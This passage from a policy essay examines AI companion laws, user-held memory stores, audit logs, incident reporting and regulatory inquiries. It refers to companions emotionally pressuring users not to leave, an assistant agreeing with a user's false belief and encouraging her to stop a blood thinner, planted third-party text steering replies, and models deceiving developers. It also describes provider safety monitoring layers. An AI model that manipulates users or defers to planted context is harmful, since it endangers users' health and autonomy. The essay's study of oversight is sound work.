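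None of these duties prohibits a companion from begging an adult to stay. An operator could send the notices, maintain the protocol, and still use every tactic that De Freitas and colleagues recorded. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300 (Padilla)* describes a follow-up bill that again addressed sexually explicit material for minors.

New York's law, in force since November 2025, applies to anyone who operates or provides an AI companion for a user. Operators must have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring people to crisis services. They must also remind users that they are not talking to a human, at the start and at least every three hours in long sessions. Unlike California's three-hour reminder, New York's applies to adults too. The state attorney general enforces the law. The law does not ban emotional pressure either.

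New York defines an AI companion as a system designed to simulate a sustained relationship, partly by retaining information from earlier sessions. If the memories are kept in the user's own data store, a company could argue that its system retains nothing. A court should be skeptical, because the companion can retrieve a user's birthday just as easily from the user's files as from the company's. Still, it can become unclear how a law written for companies that store memories applies once users store them instead.

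### Three companions, three answers

The same character could reach a user in three ways. A company could sell it as a companion that reads her data store. She could put a persona in her data store and connect a general assistant to it. Or she could write her own program that sends text to a company's model through a programming interface (API) and displays the replies. The table shows who would probably have to act under each law.

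| Set-up | EU ban on manipulation | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial companion that reads her store | The company | The company | The company |
| General assistant with a persona from her store | The assistant's provider | Probably the assistant's provider | Unclear |
| Self-built companion using a model through an API | Unclear | Probably nobody | Probably nobody |

Responsibility is clearest for a commercial companion, because the company chose how its character responds to goodbyes. The company's role is the same when the companion also draws on the user's notes. The store operator has no obvious duty under these laws unless it also offers the companion.

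A persona gives a general assistant human-like traits, in addition to its adaptation to the individual user. Future of Privacy Forum's *Concepts in AI Governance* calls the first personality and the second personalization. A provider could argue that it sold a tool for work and that the user turned it into a boyfriend. This argument is weak in California, where the definition depends on what a system is capable of, because most general assistants can sustain a friendly relationship without any persona. Even so, Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* predicts continuing uncertainty about general-purpose products. The argument is stronger in New York, where the definition depends on what a system was designed to do.

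The self-built companion fits none of the roles well. Under the AI Act, putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use," and the exemption for personal use covers only the duties of deployers. Read literally, these provisions could make a woman who builds a companion for herself its provider, with more duties than if she had bought one. A court would probably resist this result, because a provider acts under its own name or trademark, and someone who builds a program that nobody else uses hardly does that.

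A company that sells only access to a model could argue that it never supplied the companion, because Article 5's ban covers AI systems and the Act treats a model as a component of a system. The European Commission applies the ban to general-purpose systems meant for integration into other systems, so the argument depends largely on whether a court considers the API a model alone or a system. The Act's exemption for open-source software does not extend to Article 5. But a hobbyist who gives code away may not have placed it on the market, because that requires commercial activity.

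Someone in California who builds a companion chatbot only for herself does not make a platform available to anyone else. If the operator is whoever deploys the chatbot, as Bass, Berry & Sims suggest, she is the only possible operator, even though she is also the person the law was supposed to protect.

### Whether to fill the gap

The main reason to give someone else a duty to prevent manipulation is that the builder cannot prevent much of it herself. The beginners interviewed for *A Life of Its Own* could write a persona, but they had no control over how the model had learned to respond when a user says goodbye. Gaps in responsibility also attract users. If commercial companions become safer and duller, people who want more intensity may build their own or download a ready-made persona from someone who sells only the text. Chen and Hiniker point to British rules on unsolicited nude images,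 which moved the work of preventing them from users to platforms. In response, the dating app Bumble began to detect and blur them automatically.

There are serious objections. A program that one adult writes for herself is close to a diary, and she may want a difficult character for reasons that are nobody else's business. A model company often cannot tell her companion from a novelist's villain, because both require the model to plead and threaten. The company could find out more by reading conversations, but that would take away the privacy that led many people to hold their own context. There may also be few people who build their own companions, and no study has measured how often those companions manipulate them.

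These objections are weaker against requiring model companies to test their models' default behavior than against monitoring users or placing duties on private builders. A company could give its model an ordinary companion persona, say goodbye several hundred times, and count how many replies discourage the user from leaving, much as De Freitas and colleagues did with finished apps. This would not require access to anyone's data store. Users could still ask for a jealous boyfriend, but those who asked only for a friend would be less likely to get jealous behavior.

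Such a duty would miss manipulation that appears only after an assistant has accumulated months of memories, and a determined user could override the default. It would also be harder to apply to models that people download and run at home. Developers could test these models before release but could not correct every copy if a problem appeared later.

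## How oversight works when the user holds the context

A company can test how its model responds to a user's goodbye without opening anyone's context store. Finding out why an assistant encouraged Dana to stop taking her blood thinner requires the data her store released that day, because the reply depended on it. A regulator, a court's expert, an outside auditor or the provider's own safety team needs to give the same model the same input and see how it responds.

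### What it takes to reproduce a reply

A reply depends on the model version, the provider's instructions, the retrieved context, the request and chance. Chance matters because a language model normally picks each token partly at random, so the same input can produce a warning one time and encouragement the next. The table shows who holds each of these factors under the four ways of giving an assistant personal context.

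| | Provider memory | Export and import | Context store | Self-assembled assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Provider | New provider | Provider | The model's developer, or the user if she runs the model herself |
| Provider's instructions | Provider | New provider | Provider | The user, who writes them or takes them from the software she picked |
| Retrieved context | Provider | New provider | The store, and the provider if it keeps what it received | The user |
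| Request and conversation | Provider | New provider | Provider | The user, and perhaps the company that runs the model |
| Random choices | Provider, if it records them | New provider, if it records them | Provider, if it records them | Usually nobody |

If the provider stores Dana's memories, or has imported them, that company alone could rerun her conversation without asking her for anything. It would need the memories as they were in March, because memory software keeps revising them.

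If the provider kept the entries it received from the context store, an investigator can rerun the reply and learn how the model handles a false statement about a doctor next to an instruction not to argue. If the provider deleted the entries after replying, nobody can reproduce the reply without the user's store.

Explaining some failures requires the user's store, even when the provider has kept complete records. Those records can show how the model treated its input, but not what the input left out or who wrote it. Suppose Dana's store also held a correct note that her doctor would review the medicine in March, and the memory software failed to select it. The provider would have no record of the note, because the software never sent it. The provider's records also could not distinguish the four variants of her case, because the model received the same words in all of them.

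Rerunning a conversation may not reproduce a dangerous reply, because a model's replies vary by chance. If the model gives that reply one time in ten, an investigator who reruns the conversation 20 times has a 12 percent chance (0.9²⁰) of never seeing it. With 50 reruns, the chance falls to about half a percent. A few safe reruns are therefore weak evidence in the provider's favor. The investigator also needs the original model, and providers retire models within a year or two.

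### Testing with invented stores

An auditor can test an assistant before release without real people's data stores by using invented users, as the benchmarks for sycophancy and harmful requests did.

Suppose an auditor writes 25 requests for advice on health and money, such as "Is it all right to stop a medicine once I feel better?", without describing the person asking. She puts each request to the assistant 20 times with an empty store, once with each of 20 harmless stores about hobbies and food, and once with each of 20 high-risk stores. The high-risk stores contain facts such as a history of blood clots or heavy debts, along with some false statements and instructions to agree with the user. This produces 500 replies for each type of store. The table gives invented results for two assistants, X and Y.

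| Store | X: dangerous replies | Y: dangerous replies |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 5 (1%) | 30 (6%) |
| Harmless | 10 (2%) | 30 (6%) |
| High-risk | 60 (12%) | 35 (7%) |
| Average of the three | 5% | 6.3% |

X looks slightly safer on average, but it is 12 times as likely to give a dangerous reply with a high-risk store as with an empty one. This gap would be even harder to see in an average weighted by the real mix of users. If 20 percent of users had empty stores, 75 percent harmless ones and 5 percent high-risk ones, X would give dangerous replies 2.3 percent of the time and Y about 6 percent. Since X would still be safer overall, the result for high-risk stores is not enough to decide which assistant to release. But the provider can use it to see where X fails, and a bad answer with those stores is more likely to put someone in the hospital.

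The harmless stores serve as a control. If they had raised X's rate as much as the high-risk stores did, the cause would be the presence of memories rather than their content. The auditor could add a fourth group with the same high-risk sentences labeled as coming from a stranger's document. An assistant that treats these sentences exactly like the user's own words would fail Dana in variant D.

With 500 replies, chance could easily move X's 12 percent by three points in either direction. The uncertainty is larger than that because the replies involve only 20 invented people, so adding people would improve the test more than adding requests to the same 20.

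Whoever scores the assistant's replies also has to see the user's data store. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) asked professionals in health care and financial advice to invent clients of low, medium and high vulnerability. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then answered general questions without any information about these clients. OpenAI's o3 scored the safety of each answer on a seven-point scale, once without the client's profile and once with it. For the most vulnerable clients, scores for the same answers fell from about 5 ("safe") without the profile to 3 ("somewhat unsafe") with it. For the least vulnerable, scores stayed at 5 or rose to 6.

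Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts about the user's circumstances to each question. This did not fully close the gap, whether they chose the facts that users said they would disclose or those that the professionals considered most relevant. A context store can supply far more than five facts, so the result may not apply to one, but it is a reason not to assume that an assistant with more context gives safe advice. The scores came from a model that nobody had checked against human experts on a large scale, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

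Invented users let researchers know the right answer in advance, but they also limit what a test can show. *MemAudit* (2026), which tests how well assistants build up memories of simulated users, warns that its results do not cover all real behavior, especially that of people who speak several languages, guard their privacy closely or change quickly. It also found that some failures occur before anything reaches the memory, because the assistant never draws out the fact it would need. A test that starts with a finished store would miss these failures.

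A provider also cannot test its assistant with every store that users might connect. It could test a few common ones and say publicly which ones, but a user with homemade memory software would get little reassurance from the results.

### Audits that start from real users

Stanford HAI proposed in its 2026 workshop report that evaluation should follow individual users over time. It argued that current benchmarks measure isolated tasks, while memory's influence grows over months and years. An evaluator would need to know whether the retrieved context was relevant to the user, whether it improved the outcome, whether the system shared too much, and whether the memories stayed correct as the user changed. Stanford HAI would measure usefulness along with how little the system discloses, how often its memories drift or contradict each other, how easily it can repair a mistake, and how well it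 resists attacks.

The measure of repair would have been the most useful to Dana in variant C. An auditor could ask a volunteer to correct an entry, then check a week later whether the assistant still acted on the old version.

One obvious objection to an audit is that the auditor would be reading people's diaries. Stanford HAI raises the possibility of measuring on the user's device and collecting only combined results. A test program could run beside the data store, question the assistant, score its replies and send back only totals. The auditor might then learn, for example, that 4 percent of replies were dangerous, but couldn't read any of them and would have to trust a scoring model small enough to run on a phone. Stanford HAI also asks how to do this while keeping the results interpretable and repeatable.

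Letting the volunteer release a single failed case would partly solve this. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), a study of people who audit AI with the help of AI agents, recommends recording the goal of a test, the sequence of messages, the relevant context and the basis for judging the result. Someone else can then repeat the test after the company claims to have fixed the problem. The record should also separate what an agent generated from what the human auditor accepted or changed. The volunteer could replace names and dates before releasing her case, as long as the failure still occurs with the replacements.

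Researchers can also ask people to donate their data. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* used data from 80 ChatGPT users recruited through Prolific, a website that finds participants for studies. Each had at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days of active use. Nearly three-quarters were men, and only two were 65 or older. People who stopped using ChatGPT after a bad experience, or who were too ill to fill out a request, are unlikely to appear in such a sample.

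That study depended on the provider having both the memories and the conversations, which let the researchers trace each memory to the message before it. Entries in a context store are easier to donate, because the user can copy them. But the copy may contain no replies, and the provider's export may no longer contain the entries, so researchers would need both the copy and the export to connect a memory to its effects. A donor also cannot consent for the other people in her notes.

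### Knowing where an entry came from

Tests estimate how often assistants fail. To explain a particular failure, an investigator needs records from the time, starting with where each entry came from, or its provenance. Stanford HAI's design for a context store already includes each entry's source and level of confidence, and Stanford HAI also wants every entry to carry a history of changes. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what AI agents do, adds the evidence for the entry, whether that evidence still holds, and whether something later replaced it. For the false entry in variant C, a good record might look like this:

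| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Text | Her doctor has agreed she can stop the blood thinner in March |
| Origin | Conversation of February 3 |
| Who chose the words | Memory software, with its version number |
| Approved by the user | No |
| Later evidence | Conversation of February 4, in which she corrected herself |
| Status | Replaced |

Memory software that missed the correction would probably leave "later evidence" blank and mark the entry as current. The record would still help, because an investigator could use the origin to find the conversation of February 3, and from there the next day's conversation. It would also show that Dana neither worded nor approved the entry.

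Similar records can cover the steps after storage. The Darwin Agent Team's *Mi-Memory* (2026) points out that it is rarely clear from a wrong answer whether the failure began when the system took in the information, retrieved it, filtered it, assembled the model's input or generated the reply, so its design leaves a trace at each stage. A lightweight variant keeps the memories as text files with a version history on the user's machine, much like Wakita's store. The team has tested only whether that variant is feasible, and other parts of the system are still preliminary.

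### Access logs and receipts

Stanford HAI's log of accesses and changes is append-only, meaning new records can go in but nobody is supposed to change or remove old ones. The W3C Community Group's *How to Use Solid*, a guide to pods, describes how to set up such a log. The user creates a folder where an agent may add records but not edit them, and the agent logs each action before taking it. The guide treats any action missing from the log as a finding to raise with the developer.

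This protects the user against an agent that rewrites its own history, but it doesn't protect the agent's provider against a user who alters the log, because the user keeps full control of the folder. If Dana sued, the provider could object that she might have edited the log herself.

A common way to expose later changes is to chain the records together with a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. Changing a single letter produces a completely different fingerprint. *Mandato* (2026), a system for enforcing signed permissions on AI agents, links its records roughly as follows:

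$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \parallel r_i)$$

Here r is a record, h is its fingerprint, H is the hash function, and the vertical bars mean that two pieces of text are joined. Each fingerprint depends on the one before it, so removing record 7 changes the fingerprint of every later record.

Someone who controls the whole log could still alter a record and recalculate the chain. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) explains that a log kept by its operator can provide evidence of tampering, but others still have to trust the operator. The operator can address this by depositing a fingerprint of the chain at regular intervals with an outsider, who never needs to see the records. If the chain no longer matches the fingerprint, someone has changed it.

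Fingerprints of short private facts need extra protection. If an entry can only be "takes a blood thinner: yes" or "takes a blood thinner: no," anyone can calculate both fingerprints and see which one matches. *ClaimReceipt* (2026), a design for checking evaluations of AI agents, mixes a secret 32-byte random number into each fingerprint. Nobody can confirm a guess without that number, which an authorized auditor can obtain from an encrypted file.

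Even a perfect chain of records cannot show that the log is complete. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which combines chained records with outside deposits, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals because it can protect only the events that reach it. *Mandato* claims that an auditor can verify completeness, which seems plausible for requests that pass through its checkpoint but not for actions that bypass it.

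A receipt attached to the reply would list only the entries that shaped it, unlike an access log. In *MemoSync*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built something close to this for programmers who use AI coding agents. Before each step, the programmer can see and change which memories the agent has selected. The agent reports which ones it is applying, and the system checks the finished code against them.

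Before building MemoSync, Zhang and colleagues interviewed 12 developers, 11 of whom said they rarely read their growing instruction files in full and could not confirm which rules the agent followed. The researchers then compared MemoSync with automatic memory and with hand-edited files in an experiment with 132 people. MemoSync users performed significantly better on their programming tasks and, on average, understood most accurately what the agent remembered. They also checked and adjusted the memory much more often but did not report a heavier workload.

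That is encouraging, but programmers have an unusual advantage because they can run the code to see whether it follows a rule. Dana had no such test for advice about her medicine. A receipt based on the assistant's own report is also only as reliable as that report. A stricter method is to remove an entry and run the request again, but this can mislead when either of two entries would have been enough. If the statement about Dana's doctor and the instruction to support her could each have produced the same reply, removing them one at a time would suggest that neither had any effect, so the investigator would have to remove both together.

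### Who should keep the log

| Log held by | Completeness | Tampering | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user or her store operator | Covers every read of the store, but not what happened inside the provider's system | The user can edit it unless an outsider has a fingerprint | Nobody else needs to see it |
| The provider | Covers the model version, instructions, request, released entries and reply, but not the rest of the store | The provider can edit it, and has a motive to after an accident | The provider collects the context that the store was meant to keep from it |
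| A third party | Covers only what the others send | Neither side can easily change it | Good if it holds only fingerprints, poor if it holds full copies |

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an agreement among AI safety researchers, divides oversight duties by role. It asks developers to record inputs, outputs and how retrieved information influenced decisions, and to give users a way to inspect what an agent did for them. Those who deploy agents should protect the logs. Where several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them should keep the records consistent across organizations. This last duty falls to a company for a commercial assistant, but it may fall to the user for a self-assembled one, even though large organizations find the job difficult.

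Permanent logs create their own privacy problem. If a log records the full text of every read, deleting an entry from the store leaves a copy in the log. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a draft standard for people and agents who work together, recommends keeping sensitive text out of unchangeable records and storing references, fingerprints or encrypted copies instead. It says that it has not fully solved confidentiality. Even a bare list of accesses can reveal sensitive information, such as the fact that a health assistant read the folder "pregnancy" on a certain date.

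### What encryption hides from the provider

There are two main ways to let the model read the entries as plain text without the provider seeing them. The model can run on the user's own device, or in a sealed part of a server that decrypts the text for the model and prevents the server's operator from reading it.

Either method also keeps the provider's safety staff from seeing the material they monitor. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) describes how providers watch for harm in layers. Fast filters screen requests and replies as they happen, slower programs reexamine flagged conversations, and other programs periodically search the logs for problems the filters missed.

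| Safety check | Sealed server | User's device |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter on each request and reply | Can run inside the sealed part | Can run, but the user may be able to remove it |
| Closer review of flagged conversations | Only by software inside the sealed part | Only by software on the device, unless the user shares them |
| Search through many users' logs | Lost, apart from combined totals | Lost, apart from totals that users agree to send |
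| Complaints | Unaffected | Unaffected |

The provider can no longer search across many users' logs, which may be the most damaging loss. If an update made a model slightly more willing to endorse stopping a medicine, no single conversation would look alarming, but comparing thousands might reveal the change. The provider would also miss a user who, over several weeks, described plans to hurt someone, unless a filter caught one of the messages.

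Oversight would have to rely partly on complaints. In a study of generative AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people reported 38.3 percent of incidents and automated monitors detected the rest. Those incidents were faults in business services, where customers quickly notice when something stops working. But someone who gets bad advice in a friendly tone may never realize there is anything to report.

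Giving providers access to user data also creates risks. Logs can leak, courts and police can demand them, and attackers can sometimes identify people from data that a company thought was anonymous. Most people who keep a context store would therefore lose some privacy if the provider insisted on seeing everything to keep them safe. A context store by itself hides much less from the provider than sealed or local processing does.

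### Preserving a snapshot after harm

When someone gets hurt, the most urgent step is to save the state of the system. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a proposal for reporting security incidents that involve agents, recommends storing the agent's full context in a tamper-evident form, because manipulated text may be gone by the time anyone looks. In variant D, for example, if Dana had deleted the supplement seller's health plan before anyone copied it, the evidence against the seller would have been lost.

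To preserve the record, Dana or her store operator could copy the entries with their history, and the provider could save the conversation, its instructions and the exact model version. If a separate company ran the memory software, it could save the version that selected the entries. But they may not know at the time that the record will matter, since Dana's clot came weeks after the reply. So the store could keep old versions by default for a fixed period, perhaps a year, and let the user erase them sooner.

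Dana can hand over her own snapshot at any time. If she sues, a court can order her and the companies to disclose relevant evidence. Regulators can demand records from companies, and police with a warrant can search a person's devices. Outside such procedures, her complaint doesn't give the provider a general right to look through her store.

Most disputes would not justify searching a user's whole store. For example, finding out why an assistant mentioned a blood thinner does not require reading about the user's marriage. A sensible procedure would start with the entries the assistant read. If someone claims that a correction lay elsewhere in the store, a neutral examiner could search for it, give the user a chance to object, and then pass on only what bears on the claim. The provider's lawyers would never hold a full copy, and neither side could use the material outside the dispute.

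Stanford HAI goes further and suggests that conversations between people and AI deserve something close to attorney-client privilege, which generally keeps a client's confidential talks with a lawyer out of court. But a patient who sues over her treatment usually has to let the other side see the relevant medical records, and it would be unfair if Dana could quote the entries that helped her and withhold the rest. Privilege would also protect a user who had planned to harm someone else, although lawyers' privilege has an exception for clients who seek help with a crime. A narrower rule would keep a private store closed unless its owner relies on it or a judge finds specific grounds to open part of it, which would avoid most of these problems.

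### What companies have to report

Incident-reporting rules apply to companies, so Dana has no duty to report anything. The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. According to Sidhu and colleagues, a company has two days to report a disruption of infrastructure, 10 days to report a death, and 15 days to report other cases.

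Dana's second clot would count as serious harm to her health. But these deadlines apply to high-risk systems, and a general assistant usually isn't one. A separate duty covers providers of the most powerful general-purpose models and is more likely to apply to her assistant. The European Commission's draft template for high-risk systems includes the questions "What went wrong with the system?" and what the likely cause was, and leaves definite causes for a later report. A provider that never saw Dana's store could answer them only for its own part of the system.

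California's SB 53 has a much higher threshold. It covers catastrophic harm, as well as deaths or injuries that result from someone stealing or altering a model's internal parameters or from developers losing control of a model. It also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk, even before any harm occurs. Developers must report these incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition, so neither law covers one woman's blood clot.

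None of these rules covers a near miss, such as Dana getting the same dangerous encouragement from the assistant but calling her doctor anyway. Some researchers want companies to report near misses, as airlines do, while others worry that the authorities would get more reports than they could handle. When the context is in the user's own store, the user may be the only person who knows a near miss happened. Public databases such as the AI Incident Database accept reports from anyone, but a user would need an easy way to attach the relevant entries without publishing the rest of her store.

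### The US Federal Trade Commission's inquiries

Regulators can also question companies without waiting for a particular accident. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, began a study of AI companions and their effects on children and teenagers. The FTC (2025) ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information, including how they make money from users' engagement, how they test and monitor for harm, and what they do with personal information from conversations.

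The orders are compulsory. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the agency can go to court if a company does not comply, and a company can ask the agency to narrow or cancel an order. Such a study is not a law enforcement investigation and usually ends in a staff report, but it can guide later enforcement.

The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) asks how each product uses "memories, chat history, or requests for personalization or customization." It also asks how far the company, the user or both determine a character's features and style. Both questions concern who shapes an assistant's behavior, and their wording would matter a great deal if AI companions read from context stores. A company can answer them from its own design documents.

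The FTC's order requires companies to answer only from information in their "possession, custody, or control," and tells them not to collect it from individuals. If a company lacks something, it must give the names and addresses of whoever holds it. Read literally, the order might require a company whose users kept their own memories to send the agency a list of those users. The FTC is unlikely to want that, and it could ask for combined figures or recruit volunteers instead. Still, a regulator that relies on such orders would learn much more about how a companion is supposed to use memories than about what the memories contain.

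The FTC has since opened an investigation into the risks that AI companies' technology poses to consumers. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) reported on September 30 that the investigation had begun that summer. Two weeks after that report, the agency subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, and a spokesperson confirmed that the subpoenas concerned possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Axios, which first reported the subpoenas, said the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards. Companies can produce such documents wherever users keep their context, though a provider that sees less of that context will probably have fewer incidents on file.

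### Logging, sealed copies or auditors

Lawmakers could require providers to log everything their assistants read. The AI Act already requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs, and companies must retain those under their control for at least six months. Logging would preserve evidence even if the user never thought about it. The main objection is that the provider would end up with a copy of whatever the store released. Over a few years that could be most of the store, and people who had moved their context away from the provider would have gained little.

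User-held logs with sealed copies avoid this. When Dana's store releases entries, it could make a fingerprint of them using a secret random number that stays in the store. The provider would sign the fingerprint together with the model version and the time, and an outside timestamping service would record it. The provider could then delete the entries. If Dana later produced them, an expert could recalculate the fingerprint to confirm that nobody had changed them. *Mandato* notes that EU law presumes records are intact if an officially qualified service has sealed and timestamped them.

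The main objection to sealed copies is that the user controls the evidence and may lose it, delete it or refuse to produce it. Without the original text, no one can tell from a fingerprint what the text was. A user who has been harmed has good reason to keep the text, and the software can keep it for her, but a user who has used the assistant to harm someone else has good reason to destroy it. Sealing also preserves false labels, so a sealed copy can show who wrote an entry only if the store recorded the author correctly.

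Independent auditors can find faults before anyone gets hurt and do most of their work with volunteers and made-up data stores. But if an auditor found last year that an assistant gave dangerous advice in 7 percent of high-risk cases, the auditor still cannot tell whether it gave Dana dangerous advice. Auditors also depend on the provider for access to unreleased models, and often for their fees.

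For injuries like Dana's, sealed copies seem the best of these arrangements, provided that store operators make them automatically. Providers would still have to keep their own instructions and old model versions, which contain nobody's private information. Harm to other people is harder to deal with, since the woman who said that ChatGPT had fed her stalker's delusions could not have relied on him to save the evidence. A court could order the provider to keep its records of his account from the moment she complained. That would intrude on far fewer people than logging everyone's context in advance, but it would not recover anything the provider had already deleted.
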